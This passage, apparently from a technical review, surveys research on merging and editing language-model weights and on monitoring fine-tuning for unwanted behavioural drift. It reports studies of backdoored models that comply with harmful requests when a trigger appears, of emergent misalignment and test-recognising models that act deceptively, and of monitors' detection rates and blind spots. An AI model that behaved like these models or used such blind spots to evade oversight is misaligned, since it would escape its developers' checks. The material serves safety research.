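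The new method finds weights that the two models' updates push in opposite directions. For each of these weights, it keeps only the change from the model whose answers are more sensitive to that weight, as measured by Fisher information. It also randomly drops some of the smaller changes that only one model made, and enlarges the rest to compensate. The merged model usually still does worse than the better of the two models it combines.

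The contrast with SFT is less clear than the 7B results suggest. Averaging the smaller SFT models gave a MATH score below the mean of the original models' scores. Conflicting changes also can't fully explain the damage from merging, because the mathematics and code models disagreed in sign on only 1.9 per cent of weights and the merged model still lost more than half of its programming score. The paper also lists identical scores on both mathematics tests for the averages of two different 1.5B pairs, which looks like a copying error.

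A smaller experiment casts doubt on the right-angle explanation. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained one copy of Qwen3 8B on easy tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer apps, and another on harder ones. The two updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.10, yet the merged models did about as well as a model trained on both sets of tasks together. Updates nearly at right angles can therefore merge without obvious damage. But all the RL models solved only 12 to 16 per cent of 168 test tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent before training, so a moderate loss from merging could have gone unnoticed. The training was also short, used LoRA and covered only one kind of task.

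### Whether locating a behaviour shows where to edit it

Removing part of an update requires knowing which part to remove. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where a model appears to store a fact is the best place to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. To estimate where the model stored each fact, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the embedding of the prompt's subject, then measured how much of the answer's probability came back when they restored the feed-forward outputs of a few layers.

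They then edited each fact with ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success by

rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

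Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average in every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit to one layer can override what another layer holds.

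One reply is that tracing and editing were different interventions. Tracing restores the true answer when the prompt is corrupted, while ROME inserts a false answer when the prompt is clean. Hase and colleagues tested this explanation by training the model to give the true answer to the corrupted prompt. Tracing predicted the success of this edit better than that of the others, but still explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

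Weight swaps avoid the mismatch between test and edit because the two are the same operation. If restoring one block's pre-RLHF weights makes the model less polite, the researcher has found a working edit, though editing a different block might have fewer side effects.

Later tests give mixed support to localisation. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that editing facts through selected neurons worked better than through random ones. For sycophancy, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* found that steering attention heads worked better than steering feed-forward blocks or the residual stream.

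Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how such comparisons can mislead. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-weight model as the location of truthfulness. Adding a standard steering vector worked far better at those heads than at random ones. They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using a preference objective similar to DPO. With these edits, random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and in five cases editing that single head was enough to get similar results.

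The chosen heads were easier to edit with a crude method, but truthfulness did not depend on changing those particular heads. Experiments with random training masks led to a similar conclusion about learning mathematics. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a behaviour is located, and a developer who can optimise the edit may have less need for a precise location.

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research concerns facts, which have a clear subject and a single right answer. Politeness has neither, so results from editing facts may not apply to it.

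### Freezing weights

Freezing the weights behind politeness while training the rest of the model on something else does not guarantee that the model stays polite, because the inputs to those weights can still change. DPO made GPT-2's toxic neurons less active while leaving their weights almost unchanged, and later training could make a politeness neuron inactive in the same way.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) located 800 weight matrices that mattered for a task, trained only those with SFT and froze the rest, hoping to preserve performance on a second task. On arithmetic, this gave better accuracy than training all the weights. But training 800 randomly chosen matrices worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from training fewer weights.

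Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to an outdated map. The set of important components shifted during training, especially in attention, so using a map made beforehand meant freezing some components that the model would later have used. Accuracy on both tasks improved when they took the map from a model that had already finished ordinary training. Mukherjee and colleagues also needed a finished run to get the mask for retraining only the changed weights.

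The location mattered slightly more for knowledge than for the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to forget biological facts, the forgetting score was 0.736 with located matrices and 0.716 with random ones. For the pattern skill, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952.

### A trade-off in reducing agreement

Suppose an edit aims to stop a model from agreeing with users who are wrong. These numbers are invented:

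| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the user's objection is wrong | 40% | 20% |
| Agrees when the user's objection is valid | 90% | 77% |

The edit halves excessive agreement, but the model also rejects more valid corrections. Out of 1,000 objections, the number of correct responses rises from 750 to 785 if half the objections are wrong, but falls from 840 to 776 if only a fifth are wrong. The edit increases the number of correct responses only when more than about 39 per cent of objections are wrong.

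The edit divides the odds of agreeing by about 2.7 in both rows, so it has made the model more reluctant to agree without making it better at telling valid objections from wrong ones. A test containing only wrong objections would not have shown this.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct to reduce sycophancy. The steering vector was the average activation before disagreeing minus the average before agreeing. On some topics, mostly matters of taste such as cats and dogs, the unsteered model agreed with whichever side the user took. Steering cut that agreement by 89 per cent, but it also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 per cent. The two kinds of agreement looked different in the model's activations, but the vector affected both. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues silenced neurons to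 stop their model from dropping correct answers, it also stopped correcting false premises.

Sycophancy also takes several forms, and an edit may affect only one. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared steering vectors for agreement about facts and agreement about opinions. In a Gemma model, their cosine similarity was 0.84, and each vector also changed the other kind of agreement. In a Llama model, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector could change the rate of agreement about opinions by 59 per cent, but the fact vector could change it by only 19 per cent.

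### What to measure before calling an edit targeted

An evaluation of such an edit should include cases where the behaviour is right as well as cases where it is wrong. Counting how often the model agrees with the user is not enough to measure sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a reply is sycophantic only if the model shifts towards the user's cue and the answer gets worse as a result.

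Side effects can also appear in behaviours that seem unrelated. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening one behaviour could increase a second, while strengthening the second reduced the first. An edit to politeness therefore needs tests of factual accuracy, reasoning, refusals and fluency, and the effect on politeness of editing any of these needs a separate test.

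*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that the expression of a trait first rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. Comparing two edits at the same arbitrary strength can make the weaker one look more precise, so researchers should compare their side effects at strengths that change the target behaviour equally.

As with weight swaps, the comparison needs random controls. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested its steering vectors against ten random vectors of the same strength. For weight edits, researchers should add an edit optimised at a random location, the control that overturned the result for truthfulness. They should use a prompt asking for the same behaviour as the practical baseline.

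### Which interventions need a map

Adding the difference between two models' weights, or scaling a whole update up or down, requires only two models that behave differently. Merging requires two trained models and a way to test the result. A map of the weights' functions could help resolve conflicts between the two models' updates, but Wu and colleagues' method uses only a general measure of sensitivity, which doesn't identify what any weight does.

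Removing one part of an RLHF update while keeping the rest requires a map of what the changed weights do, though a crude one may be enough. A developer could try restoring each block to its pre-RLHF weights in turn and keep the swap with the best trade-off, without learning how the block works. Freezing weights requires the most reliable map, because the map has to remain accurate while the other weights change. The evidence for freezing is also the weakest, so protecting a behaviour will probably depend more on including examples of it in later training and testing for it afterwards.

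## Monitoring the weights for unwanted drift

Balashov also suggested monitoring the changed weights for unwanted drift, which is a change in a model's behaviour during later training that the developer did not intend. Kaplan (2026) reports a likely example in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. After Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was fine-tuned on correct medical advice, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points.

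Whether a change counts as drift depends on what the developer wanted. If a model becomes curt after training on legal summaries, it has drifted if the developer wanted it to stay warm, but not if the developer asked for brevity. The weights don't record what the developer wanted, so anyone monitoring them has to link their measurements to behaviour the developer has decided to protect.

### Distance, direction and activation shift

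If θ stands for the weights before a stretch of training and θ′ for the weights after it, a monitor can measure

distance = ‖θ′ − θ‖

direction = (θ′ − θ) / ‖θ′ − θ‖

activation shift = (average activation after − average activation before) · d

where d is a known direction in the residual stream, such as one for rudeness.

How far the weights move is weak evidence of drift. The matched rotations of an attention head's value and output matrices described earlier can move its weights a long way without changing its output, while DPO more than halved GPT-2's toxicity with very small weight changes.

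Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, compared several signals as alarms for emergent misalignment. This side effect occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using SFT with LoRA, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its scored answers to general questions were misaligned. They calibrated each alarm on four training datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from models trained on three other datasets.

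| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | Safe checkpoints flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the whole weight update | 50.2 | 16.7 |
| Size of the weight update in each layer | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| Distance moved by the average activation | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Activation shift along one "evil" direction | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Activation shifts along seven trait directions | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Checking the size of the whole update missed half of the dangerous checkpoints. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) also emphasises direction, arguing that, for a fixed amount of behavioural drift, fine-tuning methods differ in which directions they can move, not in how far they move.

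A monitor that watches only a fixed list of weights, such as those RLHF changed, can also miss drift, because later training can change the model through other weights, as the experiments with random masks suggest. If the list covers 20 per cent of the weights and someone trains only weights from the other 80 per cent, the monitor records no change, whatever the model has learned. Ordinary training would usually change some weights on the list, but those changes wouldn't distinguish harmful training from harmless training, since runs on preferences and on mathematics changed many of the same weights.

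### Flagging inputs that activate a new behaviour

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the leading directions of a weight update to find inputs that activate newly trained behaviour. They:

1. subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, for the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix in each layer;
2. apply SVD to each difference and keep the 20 largest write directions, which gives 40 per layer;
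3. run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activation at any token;
4. flag a new input if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

If the similarity with one direction has always been between −0.10 and 0.15, a prompt that produces 0.40 raises an alert. The method needs no examples of the behaviour, only the original weights and ordinary text.

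The main tests used models with a backdoor, which comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains a secret trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan measured false positives on ordinary conversations and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Training that planted the backdoor | Triggered completions flagged (%) | False positives, conversations (%) | False positives, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
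| LoRA, four types of trigger | 100 | 0.20–0.42 | 0.20–0.39 |
| LoRA, multi-trigger | 66.7 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| All weights, three types of trigger | 93.3–100 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.07–0.12 |
| PPO with poisoned feedback, five models | 99.8 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The paper's overall detection rate of 93 to 100 per cent excludes the multi-trigger LoRA model. The paper attributes that model's low rate to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. However, a retrained model with unusual trigger words reached only 69.7 per cent.

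The PPO models are the closest to RLHF, because an attacker had planted their backdoors through the feedback data. Monitoring direction was again more reliable than monitoring distance. An alarm based on the size of the activation difference between the two models caught 11.5 to 97.4 per cent of triggered prompts, depending on the model, at a false positive rate of 2 per cent. The method was less consistent on three models trained to forget a subject, where it flagged 36 to 95 per cent of completions about that subject.

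A backdoor is unusually easy to separate from ordinary use because its behaviour appears only with the trigger. If RLHF instead made a model slightly ruder in every conversation, no conversation would stand out, because the ranges come from running the fine-tuned model and would already include the rudeness.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to look for broad changes in the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the most extreme similarities out of a million and had a language model describe what those conversations had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. Qwen used emoji most, in 50 per cent of replies where they would be appropriate, but OLMo used them in 26 per cent and Llama in only 6 per cent, so the number of directions is a poor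 measure of how much a behaviour has changed. The comparisons start from the base models, so they include changes made by SFT.

### How many alerts are genuine

A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent raises about 10,000 false alerts per million ordinary prompts. If another 100 prompts contain a trigger and the monitor catches all of them, only about one alert in 101 is genuine. At the 0.70 per cent rate measured for the PPO models, the monitor would still raise 7,000 false alerts.

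The false alert rate should fall as the ranges widen. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that with t directions and about n earlier conversations, the chance of a false alert on the next conversation is at most about 2t/n. They leave out the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. The bound is 5.2 per cent after 45,000 conversations and 0.23 per cent after a million. It assumes that future conversations resemble earlier ones, which may not hold when a product gains new users. Because the range widens after every alert, a second prompt with the same trigger may not raise one.

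In the test by Nghiem and colleagues, 46 per cent of the checkpoints were dangerous. If dangerous checkpoints were rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false. With only 10 in 1,000 dangerous, the alarm based on seven traits would catch nearly all 10 but also raise about 20 false alarms, so one alarm in three would be genuine. With the alarm based on the single "evil" direction, about one in 27 would be genuine.

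### Following a model's character during training

That "evil" direction is a persona vector, in the same family as the directions for rudeness described earlier. Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to Lambert, the method needs only a description of the trait in words, and the vectors can be used for monitoring as well as steering. A developer can run each checkpoint on the same prompts and measure how far its average activation has moved along the vector.

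Nghiem and colleagues extended this to honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They found a direction for each trait before fine-tuning, then measured shifts along these directions on 115 neutral prompts every ten training steps. The choice of traits mattered, as monitoring seven directions for qualities such as humour, formality and warmth instead missed 36.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints.

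The alarm rarely gave advance warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the model crossed the 6 per cent threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. It is mainly useful for deciding when to run tests of behaviour that take more resources.

The alarm's performance also depended on the training set-up. When training changed all the weights instead of a LoRA correction, the alarm missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it missed all of them before Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated it and 16.4 per cent afterwards. It did not work reliably on models that were already misaligned when training began. Nghiem and colleagues did not test RL.

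Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the relevant directions without choosing the traits in advance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and ranked its 2.1 million features by how much their activity increased after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the model with the top 1,000. The feature they call the "toxic persona" was the most effective at producing misalignment in the original model, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

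This feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero when 25 per cent of the health advice examples were bad, or 75 per cent of the code examples. The alert at 5 per cent could be a false alarm, or it could be an early warning of a fault that the tests missed. Evidence for an early warning comes from a model trained to cheat on coding problems. The feature also became more active in that model, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

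Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with RL, by rewarding o3-mini for incorrect answers, so the problem is not confined to SFT. However, their detailed analysis of features covers only models trained with SFT. They point out that their audit was fairly easy, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

Later work supports the link between these features and behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way returned their misalignment rates to near the original levels. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona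 directions before any misaligned model exists, as a monitor would have to do. It also criticises earlier work for reporting the similarity between successive checkpoints without comparing it with the similarity expected by chance.

Kaplan's experiments show the need for a baseline. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varied the share that was harmful, and applied the method of Nghiem and colleagues. At 75 per cent harmful, the model's activations moved 71 per cent as far along the power-seeking direction as they did when all the advice was harmful. The activations revealed a change that the standard behavioural test, in which the model reasoned before answering, did not detect. On that test, the model turned down extra resources or influence about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it did so 30 points less often.

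But training on correct advice had already moved the model along that direction without making its behaviour less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. A simple threshold on the shift would have flagged harmless training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise recommends comparing each run with a matched benign one.

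### What developers report about their own checkpoints

Anthropic has published some of its comparisons between checkpoints. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, released in September 2025, researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one by using

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

for each possible next token. With α at 1, a token that scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets a score of 3, so rare new behaviour becomes easier to see. The most notable effect outside the tests for misalignment was greater bluntness. When a user was wrong, the amplified model sometimes began with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks that reducing sycophancy probably caused this, and warns that going too far could make the model rude.

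Two later disclosures by Anthropic fit this pattern, showing small drifts in politeness that nobody appears to have introduced deliberately. In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that a feature for "blunt speech" became substantially more active during training, while features for deception and for recognising tests did not. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies.

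Anthropic also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour was affected by features related to recognising tests, which had become more active during training. The finished model took no misaligned actions in 100 artificial scenarios, but suppressing some of these features raised the rate to as much as 8 or 9 per cent. Suppressing ten random features had no such effect. An earlier snapshot was more sensitive to the same intervention. Anthropic concludes from this that the model had improved partly by recognising tests and partly for other reasons.

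Monitoring may since have become more routine. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and checked them for features linked to cheating, deception, recognising tests and distress.

These comparisons mostly use activations and behaviour rather than lists of changed weights.

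### What a monitor of ordinary RLHF would need

A developer would first need evidence that the signal is linked to behaviour. Steering along a direction can show that the direction affects politeness, but the developer must also check that shifts along it during training predict how polite the model becomes. The behavioural test must be precise enough to detect those changes in politeness. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points in Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen with reasoning off and in Llama. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

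Developers would have to measure the monitor's error rate on training runs like those it will be used on. In the main test by Nghiem and colleagues, the alarm never went off in the 12 runs that remained safe. Because there were so few runs, the true chance of a false alarm in a given run could still be more than 20 per cent, and all 12 used the same kind of data, number sequences. A more demanding experiment with harmless sports advice gave false alarms at only 0.9 per cent of safe checkpoints, but both experiments used SFT. For RLHF, a developer could run DPO on pairs whose preferred answer is chosen at random, to measure how far the signals move when the data contains no consistent preference.

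The monitor would also have to detect drift that nobody planted. Crosscoders and Diff Interpretation Tuning might suggest changes that the developer had not thought to look for, but a fair test can start with a known change. DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon an answer when a user objected and OLMo 2 more likely to, and neither effect seems to have been deliberate. Researchers could build a monitor from each model's SFT checkpoint, apply it to the DPO checkpoint, and record a prediction before testing the behaviour. A useful monitor would predict the direction of each change, whereas a measure of the distance between checkpoints could show only that both models had changed.
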